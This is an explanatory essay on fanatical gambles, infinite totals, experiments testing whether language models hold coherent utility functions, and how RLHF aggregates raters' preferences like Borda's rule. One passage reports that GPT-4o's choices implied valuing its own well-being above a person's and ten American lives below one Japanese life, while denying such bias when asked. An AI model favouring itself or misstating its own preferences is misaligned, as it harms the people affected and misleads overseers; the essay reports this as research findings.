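If a plan would save 0, 2 and 1 people in the three situations, saving three more in the first gives P, and saving one more in every situation gives Q, so by the principle Q is better than P. The same reasoning makes R better than Q when we start from 1, 0 and 2, and P better than R when we start from 2, 1 and 0. The rankings therefore form a circle, even though all three plans offer the same chances of saving one, two or three people. Nobody would set the threshold at one third, but a threshold of one in a trillion produces a similar circle of a trillion plans.

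### Why some philosophers would take the gamble

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism and distrust the intuition against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Other arguments don't assume expected value theory. Suppose 10³⁰ people are in danger, and the gamble has one chance in 10²⁰ of saving them all. An alternative plan divides them into 10²⁰ groups of ten billion, picks one group at random and saves it. Each person has one chance in 10²⁰ of surviving under either option. The two options are therefore equally good by Anteriority, the condition that gambles are equally good if everyone has the same prospects in both. But the plan is certain to save ten billion people, which is better than saving a million. By transitivity, the gamble is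 also better than saving a million.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk likewise defends a form of fanaticism that applies only to rescues. The argument is meant to be compatible with some forms of risk aversion and even with some doubts about adding up benefits.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the argument from Anteriority seriously but rejects its main premise. In his counterexample, a black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and humanity can build only one of two spaceships. The first works only if the universe is vast and contains many other civilizations, and the second only if it is small and we are alone. The two possibilities are equally likely, and everyone's prospects are the same with either ship. Tarsney would build the second, because the first leaves an even chance that no civilization survives anywhere in the universe. If it is reasonable to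 care about how people's fates combine, it is also reasonable to prefer the certain rescue of ten billion people to the gamble.

Wilkinson's strongest argument starts from our uncertainty about things we can't change, such as how well people's lives went in the ancient Indus Valley, and doesn't use Anteriority. Someone who ranks outcomes by total well-being has to include the past. For any target total, we can ask how much each option improves the chance of reaching it. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of the target by no more than one life. A gamble with a huge prize makes the difference whenever it succeeds and the shortfall is no larger than the prize.

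Suppose the rest of the world has a 1/2 chance of falling short of some target for total value, and a one-in-a-million chance of falling short by no more than one life. Saving one life then raises the chance of reaching the target by one in a million. A gamble with one chance in 100,000 of a large enough prize raises it by about five in a million, because the prize makes the difference in the half of cases where the world would otherwise fall short. If the uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every target, which means it stochastically dominates the sure benefit. Even an opponent of fanaticism should then choose the gamble.

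Now suppose that years of research could tell her exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. Whatever she learned, she would again be comparing a sure benefit with a tiny chance of a huge one, and would no longer prefer the gamble. So she must prefer the gamble now while knowing that she would change her mind whatever she found out. She can avoid this if her choice depends on what happened there, as it does if utility has a ceiling, but Wilkinson thinks this dependence is even worse.

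This is a serious objection, but fanatics have a similar problem. Someone with two St Petersburg tickets also knows that, whatever the first one pays, she will then prefer the second. A fanatic gains nothing by dismissing that case for having no largest prize, because Wilkinson's case likewise needs a past with no worst possible value. If there were a worst value, saving a life would guarantee a total at least one life above it and the gamble would not, so the gamble would no longer dominate. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends an argument of this type against objections from the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

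Whether the argument applies in practice depends on how uncertain we are. Wilkinson reports that, for one family of probability distributions, it applies only if the spread is at least the sure benefit divided by the gamble's chance of success. To favour a one-in-a-billion chance over saving one life for certain, we would have to be uncertain by about a billion lives, which is plausible given how little we know about past people and animals. To favour a chance of one in 10²⁰ over saving a million people, we would have to be uncertain by about 10²⁶ lives.

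Tarsney thinks a rational person may put a ceiling on utility or leave some of these trade-offs unranked, but cannot rationally accept every fanatical gamble or refuse every one. He still expects such a person to choose much as an expected value maximizer would in many charitable decisions, because of uncertainty about the rest of the world.

Beckstead and Thomas describe another way in which an opponent of fanaticism might be drawn back in, through doubt about her own moral theory. Suppose she is 99.9% confident in the ceiling described above and 0.1% confident that value simply increases with the number of lives. She ranks options by the weighted sum

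0.999 × n/(n + 10⁹) + 0.001 × n/10⁹.

Saving a million people scores about 0.001, and the gamble on 10³⁰ people scores about 0.01. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, and always prefers an option that is better on some theory and worse on none, must use a weighted sum of this kind. A theory that sets no upper limit on value will dominate the sum once the numbers are large enough. A person can avoid this by following only the theory she finds most probable, but then her remaining doubts don't affect what she does.

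### Infinite totals

Anyone who accepts these gambles on finite prizes must also pursue infinite ones. If a tiny chance of some finite number of good lives is better than a million for sure, the same chance of infinitely many is better too. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would save one person from malaria, or on research into a form of matter on which happy minds might run forever in the far future. If funding the research has any chance of bringing about infinitely many happy lives, its expected value is infinite.

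But buying bednets might also lead to infinitely many happy lives through some unlikely chain of events. Both options then have infinite expected value, and the calculation favours neither. The donor could instead compare the probabilities of an infinite result. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects that a fanatic would then have to keep searching for tiny differences between such probabilities. An absolute ban on killing leads to the same difficulty if one treats killing as an infinite loss.

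Beckstead and Thomas suggest that protecting humanity's long-term future may be the best policy whether one counts finite or infinite benefits. But counting infinite benefits would make the reasons for ordinary choices very odd. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

Utilitarians have trouble with infinite populations even when nothing is uncertain. For example, worlds A and B might each have infinitely many planets. On every planet in world A, three people have a well-being of 10 and one has −10. On every planet in world B, one person has 10 and three have −10. World A seems far better, but both worlds contain infinitely many people at 10 and infinitely many at −10, so the total well-being in each is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

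Adding planet by planet doesn't solve the problem, because the sum for A, unlike a finite sum, depends on the order in which we count people. Planet by planet, we get 20 + 20 + … for A and −20 − 20 − … for B. But we can also count the people in A by taking one person at 10, then three at −10, and repeating. We still reach everybody eventually, and the sum is now −20 − 20 − …, exactly as in B.

A utilitarian could rank A above B by adding up well-being within larger and larger regions of space, but the ranking would then depend on where people live. Moving people between planets could turn A into B without making anyone better or worse off. And if our universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, which current cosmology does not rule out, saving a million of them still leaves the total undefined. A ceiling on utility doesn't help, because calculating n/(n + 10⁹) requires a total.

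## Whether language models have utility functions

An agent that maximized expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, would have to accept some very strange gambles. We can find out only by experiment whether any existing machine is such an agent, or maximizes utility at all. Since 2025 researchers have run many such experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict text and then adjust them using people's judgments of their answers. They don't write in a utility function, so any that fits a model's choices is a by-product of training. In these experiments, a model "prefers" the option it chooses more often, whether or not the choice involves anything like wanting.

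### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

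To turn the answers into numbers, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two variances add up to 1, for example, a gap of 1 between the averages means that the model chooses x 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98%. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the averages and variances that best fitted each model's choices.

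They also counted preference cycles among triples of outcomes. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'.

So the larger models rank these outcomes fairly consistently. But even a very simple program can have a utility function in this sense. If a program always chose the description that comes first alphabetically, its choices would never form a cycle and a utility function would predict them perfectly, but nobody would say it had values.

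Mazeika and colleagues next tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, a test that a program ranking options alphabetically would fail. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The same trend appeared when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, a Democrat's victory in the 2028 US presidential election is a gamble over which Democratic candidate wins.

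This test is the closest to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but it is stricter than their axioms in one respect. The axioms guarantee that on some scale, a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The experimenters had already fixed the scale by how decisively a model chooses between outcomes, so a model could satisfy every axiom and still fail the test. But a small average error doesn't rule out particular violations of independence, such as the preferences Allais described.

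Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Utilities fitted to choices between two options therefore partly predict answers to open questions, but they leave many answers unexplained.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates between lives. For outcomes consisting of N lives in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

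U(N) = a × ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Then one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied roughly this rate. They also implied that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country's people if someone asks it outright.

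An exchange rate of ten to one shows that a model is biased, but not how strongly. Even a weak preference can produce that rate if the model's utilities rise slowly with the number of lives. Suppose a is only 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is still ten to one, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. If the variances again add up to 1, a model with these utilities would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time.

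The curve also differs from a utilitarian's. On a logarithmic scale, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, whereas a utilitarian would count the second gain as ten times as large. An agent that maximized the expected value of ln N would save ten people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving one or ninety.

### Better versions of the same outcome

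Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the 2025 list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one relevant feature. After people and another model checked the results, 100 outcomes remained, each with seven levels including the original. They compared every level with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair, with each option coming first in half the trials.

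For example, suppose the outcome is that a village gets an electricity generator, which barely works at level 1 and is excellent at level 7. The fixed statement is that the village gets a footbridge. Two models choose the generator this many times out of 20:

| Quality of the generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
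| Unsteady model | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The steady model passes the monotonicity test because its numbers never fall as the generator improves. The unsteady model fails at level 5 because it usually chooses the level-4 generator over the footbridge but chooses the footbridge over the level-5 generator. If it also chooses level 5 over level 4 in a direct comparison, its preferences form a cycle. The models that Ajayi and colleagues tested got such comparisons right about 97% of the time on average, so their failures don't come from misjudging which version is better.

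With 100 outcomes and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 such sequences, and its score is the percentage that never decrease. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the question at length before it answers.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
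| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score in five of these six models, but greater capability did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller version, Mini, with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Anyone who expects the risk of exploitation to make capable agents coherent would have predicted higher scores from the more capable models, though none of these models had been losing money to a trader who exploited their inconsistencies.

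The test is strict enough that a drop from 18 wins to 17 counts as a failure, even though it creates no cycle. If a model's seven numbers were all different and in random order, only one sequence in 5,040 would pass, so even a score of 25% is far above chance. 77% of the sequences showed a statistically reliable upward trend. But the test also passes a model that never chooses the generator, however good the generator is, because all seven of the model's numbers are zero. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat across the levels, so its high score may partly reflect comparisons in which the level made no difference.

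These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the 2025 experiments. Cycles are likely only among options that are nearly tied, and most of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in value, whereas neighbouring levels of the same outcome are nearly tied by design. A model can therefore have a reliable rough ranking, which improves with capability, without reliably ordering options that are close in value.

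### How the wording and order change the answer

Forcing a model to choose between "A" and "B" makes its preferences look complete, because a model with no preference still has to pick one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal" or "depends". They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from the models' answers to abstract questions about which value matters more and once from their choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

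For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline the abstract questions, presumably because only its firmer preferences were left. But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, agreement fell to zero or below for many of them. Part of that fall is statistical, since few decisive answers remained to rank. Still, every model declined at least 48% of the abstract questions, so forcing a choice creates many preferences that a model would not otherwise express. Some of these refusals may correspond to the preferential gaps that philosophers describe, while others may just be sensible replies to vague questions.

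Pooling answers can also make a model appear to have a ranking that it doesn't have. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. They tested each model at six levels of severity and with the acts in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer to every question. The model followed such a ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every question in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of its violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

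When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, with bodily harm or something close to it at the top. For three of those four, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. A made-up example shows how this can happen, where the numbers are the probabilities that a model judges the first act worse.

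| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of presentation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The reverse order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In one order, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the opposite order, it reverses all three judgments. But on average, A ranks worst, then B, then C.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders. This is a reasonable way to cancel a simple habit of picking the first option, but it means their low rate of cycles describes an average, not the answer a user gets by asking once. Wasson and colleagues' method is limited too, because they used the probabilities of a model's first word, before it could reason.

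Numerical values can also depend on wording. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) estimates how a model values people's time from its yes-or-no answers to offers of compensation. GPT-5.4 Mini set almost the same price for every continent under one wording and clearly different prices under two others, while the prices set by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied much less with the wording. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), five versions of each prompt changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3%, but changed their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%.

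### Rewards that make no difference

If a model has goals, it should presumably work harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's utilities for policies and for saving people of different nationalities and religions and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, framed as competitions. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which reward was attached to each.

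The entry with the preferred reward won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached.

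An expected utility maximizer that believed the promise and could write a better essay would have done so. The models may not have treated the promise as real, but if so, their preferences between imaginary outcomes are a poor guide to how they will act in such cases. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, while the effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent. This is a reason to worry about biased advice even if the models have no drive to bring about the outcomes they favour.

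### Choosing investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on a narrower set of choices. Each option was an investment portfolio with a stated average return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. After correction for the order of the options, every model ranked a portfolio above any other that had a lower average return and a higher standard deviation. Cycles were rare, with transitivity scores ranging from 0.857 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

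The models' weak point was their sensitivity to irrelevant options. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed the odds of choosing between those two. On a scale where 1 means that the odds stay the same, models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. This does not violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing gambles. But it casts doubt on any method that infers the size of a utility difference from how often a model picks one option, because the inferred difference can depend on what else is on the menu even when the model's ranking stays the same.

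Buchanan and Foster then summarized each model's attitude to risk with a single number, β, in the formula

V = m − β × (s² + m²).

This is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return, so it is an ordinary expected utility in which each extra percentage point is worth slightly less than the one before. All 12 models were averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an average of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier portfolio scores higher when β = 0.003 (7.9 against 4.6), but the safer one scores higher when β = 0.011 (3.6 against −3.1). Someone who asks a model to invest her money without saying how much risk she wants may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company made the model.

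The formula assumes expected utility, so fitting it to the models' choices doesn't test that theory against rivals such as Buchak's. It describes the choices of most of the models well, but is less accurate for the two from Anthropic. The researchers also retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen value of β, and its later choices closely matched that target. Developers can therefore set a model's utility function, at least in this narrow area.

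### Training a model to maximize

In most of these experiments, researchers try to infer utilities from a model's choices. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, instead supplied the costs and checked whether six small models could act on them. In one case, a model reads about a student and estimates the chance that he will drop out. Offering support to a student who would have stayed wastes 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. The expected costs are equal when the chance of dropping out is

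100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%,

so the model should offer support whenever its estimate is higher than that. At an estimate of 20%, for instance, doing nothing has an expected cost of 200 and offering support has one of 80.

Before training, when the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. They also changed their probability estimates when the researchers mentioned the stakes, although the evidence was the same. An expected utility maximizer would not change its estimates for this reason, because how bad an event would be is not evidence of whether it will happen.

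Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on its own probability estimates, paired with the decisions that minimized expected cost. After being trained to write out the calculation, three of the larger models got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong when the costs appeared in a familiar form. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. Models trained to answer directly still got between 16% and 43% of decisions wrong when they had not seen any presentation of that type in training.

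This training teaches the model a method, but the values come from whoever writes the prompt, so the same model could minimize costs for a charity or a swindler.

### Consistent values need not be good or utilitarian

Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an agent only if its values are both coherent and reasonable. Consistency tests measure only coherence. A model that always ranked ten American lives below one Japanese life could pass all of them, and making it more consistent would make it apply that bias more reliably.

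A model can be consistent without being utilitarian. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fairly small models on 90 moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large person off a footbridge into its path. Without further instructions, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm to a person ahead of reducing total harm. All ten shifted when given a different order of priorities, though several did not follow it reliably.

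In a better-known version of the dilemma, you can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models all considered this permissible and labelled their reasoning utilitarian. The label may mean little, because most people who believe in constraints would also pull the lever. The footbridge case is a better test. One person dies and five live in both cases, so a utilitarian who looked only at those results would treat them alike.

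*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares the lever and footbridge dilemmas within the same four models. Asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, all four gave mostly utilitarian answers. GPT-4o often refused to answer when the question was "Should I" pull it, and an earlier study had counted such refusals as non-utilitarian. On the footbridge, models that reason before answering gave more utilitarian answers than the others, but they often refused to answer or rejected the push. A test that uses only one wording could therefore make the same model's answers look either utilitarian or consistent with moral constraints, depending on the wording.

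Models also break moral rules more often when the consequences are more prominent. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that 19 of 22 models usually kept to moral rules such as "do not kill" in difficult dilemmas. Spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly or making the victims relatives typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. A utilitarian might respond to the stated benefits if they were new information, but would see no reason to give relatives extra weight.

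Medicine provides the clearest case of a steady value that is neither utilitarian nor typical of people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models who should receive a scarce kidney. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet, and the other did not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, close to people's 4.42. But most people would give the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose to allocate it at random and judged it unfair to decide by past behaviour. The same pattern appeared for lung cancer and hip replacement, and letting the models reason did not bring their allocations closer to people's.

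A utilitarian would first ask which patient would gain more from the kidney, and a patient who still drinks heavily might gain less. The models' answers are closer to Diamond's defence of tossing a coin to decide who gets a kidney.

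## What a model trained on many people's preferences maximizes

A language model's preferences come partly from the people who judged its answers during training. Developers use those judgments to train a second program that scores answers, and adjust the model until its answers score well. When the judges disagree, which answer counts as best depends on how the developers combine the judgments. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports using a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the standard training method computes something closer to an election result.

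### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show a rater a prompt and two possible answers, and she picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, they fit a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

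σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a neural network calculates the score r from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

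The chatbot then learns to give answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(k × r),

where a larger k means stronger optimization.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, so it treats disagreement between raters as random error. This is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but less reasonable when they are judging a joke about religion, because two careful raters may want different things.

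### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what the method computes when raters really disagree. Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The best-fitting scores then satisfy, for every answer y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

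If the left side were smaller than the right, raising r(y) would fit the data better, and if it were larger, lowering r(y) would. The right side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random person prefers y to a random rival answer. The left side depends on y only through r(y) and rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in eighteenth-century France, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation in 1929 while studying tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated the result for RLHF.

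Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to B and A is most people's favourite. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which wrongly imply that 58% of people prefer B to A. No scores could match all three percentages, because A beats B and C by the same margin, which would require B and C to have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C. If A and B were equally likely before training, the chatbot would give B about 1.4 times as often as A with k = 1, and about 21 times as often with k = 10.

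Borda's rule rewards answers that most people find acceptable. That can be good in a chatbot with millions of users, but critics complain that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

Many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's choice. The reward then ranks answers by Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority, and A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF also respects majorities if only one person judges each pair, though the "majority" on a pair is then that one person's choice.

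### How strongly people care

To compare these verdicts with a utilitarian's, we need utilities that are comparable between people. Suppose they are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second group (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.2 |

A utilitarian would choose A. If the first group's utility for B were 0.9 instead of 0.1, everyone's ranking would stay the same, but B's average would rise to 0.94 and the utilitarian would choose B. No method that uses only the rankings can match the utilitarian's choice in both cases.

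Real choices contain more information than a ranking, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If developers asked one person about the same pair many times, they could estimate how strongly she prefers one option to the other. But they usually pool everyone's answers, and a 60–40 split may come from people who are nearly indifferent or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

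*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two options. For 70% of users, the first option is better by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30% it is worse by M units. The first group chooses it 73% of the time, so it wins at least 0.7 × 0.73, or about 51%, of all comparisons, however large M is. RLHF therefore favours the first option even though it lowers average utility by 2.3 units when M is 10 and by 29.3 when M is 100.

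Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. After training on their ratings, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. That saves most users a little time but may leave a poorer student unaware that she could afford college.

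This happens because σ flattens out as the gap in utility grows. If the chance of preferring y to z rose linearly with the difference in utility, the Borda score would rise linearly with average utility, and both would rank the answers alike. Because σ flattens, someone with an enormous stake has hardly more influence than someone with a large one. Aouad and colleagues show that, for one standard distribution of the data, RLHF weights each user by the variance of her choices, p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a 50–50 choice and about 0.01 for a 99–1 choice, so RLHF gives less weight to the users who are surest of what they want.

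*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can always recover the average of raters' rewards from their pooled comparisons, even with only two raters, two answers and unlimited comparisons.

### Arrow's theorem

Borda's rule isn't the only one with awkward results. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one social ranking. It has four conditions:

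- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever rankings people have.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for gambles.)
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.

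No rule satisfies all four conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is a rule of this type, so its designers have given up one condition, usually without saying which.

Borda's rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40% in the example. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, puts B on top. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same reversal with five people choosing a favourite colour. Majority voting on each pair avoids this reversal but can produce a cycle, as it did for the three company directors, so it doesn't always give a transitive ranking.

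Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% who want A pretend to rank C above B, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A wins. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that every non-dictatorial rule for picking a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards lying.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Adding up utilities meets the other requirements. It gives a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and A's lead of 0.6 to 0.46 doesn't depend on whether C is available. But adding up utilities requires a way to compare the strength of preferences between people. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each person's utilities are on a separate, arbitrary scale. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to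 1 doesn't solve the problem, because adding an option that nobody wants can then change the winner.

Developers could ask raters for numerical scores instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to such scores by least squares gives the average score. This average would be a utilitarian reward if a 7 meant the same thing from every rater. A council makes the same assumption when it adds up residents' scores for a park.

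### Duplicates and broken unanimity

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with, and a language model may produce many versions of one answer and few of another. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris. 60% prefer the one about romance to the one about art, 55% prefer romance to food, and 70% prefer art to food. The Borda scores are 0.575 for romance and 0.55 for art. If we add a paraphrase of the food description that people judge the same as the original, their preferences between romance and art don't change, but romance falls to about 0.57 and art rises to 0.6.

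Procaccia and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater. The reward model scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest after they added near-duplicates. They proved that standard RLHF is sensitive to near-duplicates in general, though they don't claim to know how often this matters in practice.

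Their solution is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one of their examples, an answer has a weight of 0.375. After a near-duplicate is added, the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, which add up to slightly more than the original weight, so the rewards stay almost the same. But somebody has to decide how to measure closeness, and by many measures two answers with opposite meanings are close if they differ only in the word "not".

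Another failure arises because a real reward model can't give every answer an arbitrary score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. It proves that with the usual ways of fitting the weights, the reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Its ranking can also differ from the majority's, even when majority votes on every pair form a consistent ranking that some weights would reproduce.

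In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this happens with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose, for example, that she values an answer at 0.1 × detail + warmth. The reward model must also use a weighted sum of detail and warmth, and the squares of its weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the rater | Reward if nearly all the weight is on detail |
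|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers X to both Y and Z, and Z to Y. The easiest way to fit her choices is to separate X from Y and Z as widely as possible, which means putting nearly all the weight on detail. The reward then ranks Y above Z. Ranking that pair correctly would worsen the fit on the other two pairs by much more than it would improve the fit on this one.

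Ordinary training has no such strict limit on the weights, but disagreement among raters has a similar effect. When raters disagree about a pair, a large gap in reward predicts some of their choices badly, so fitting keeps the weights small overall and puts the most weight where it improves the fit most.

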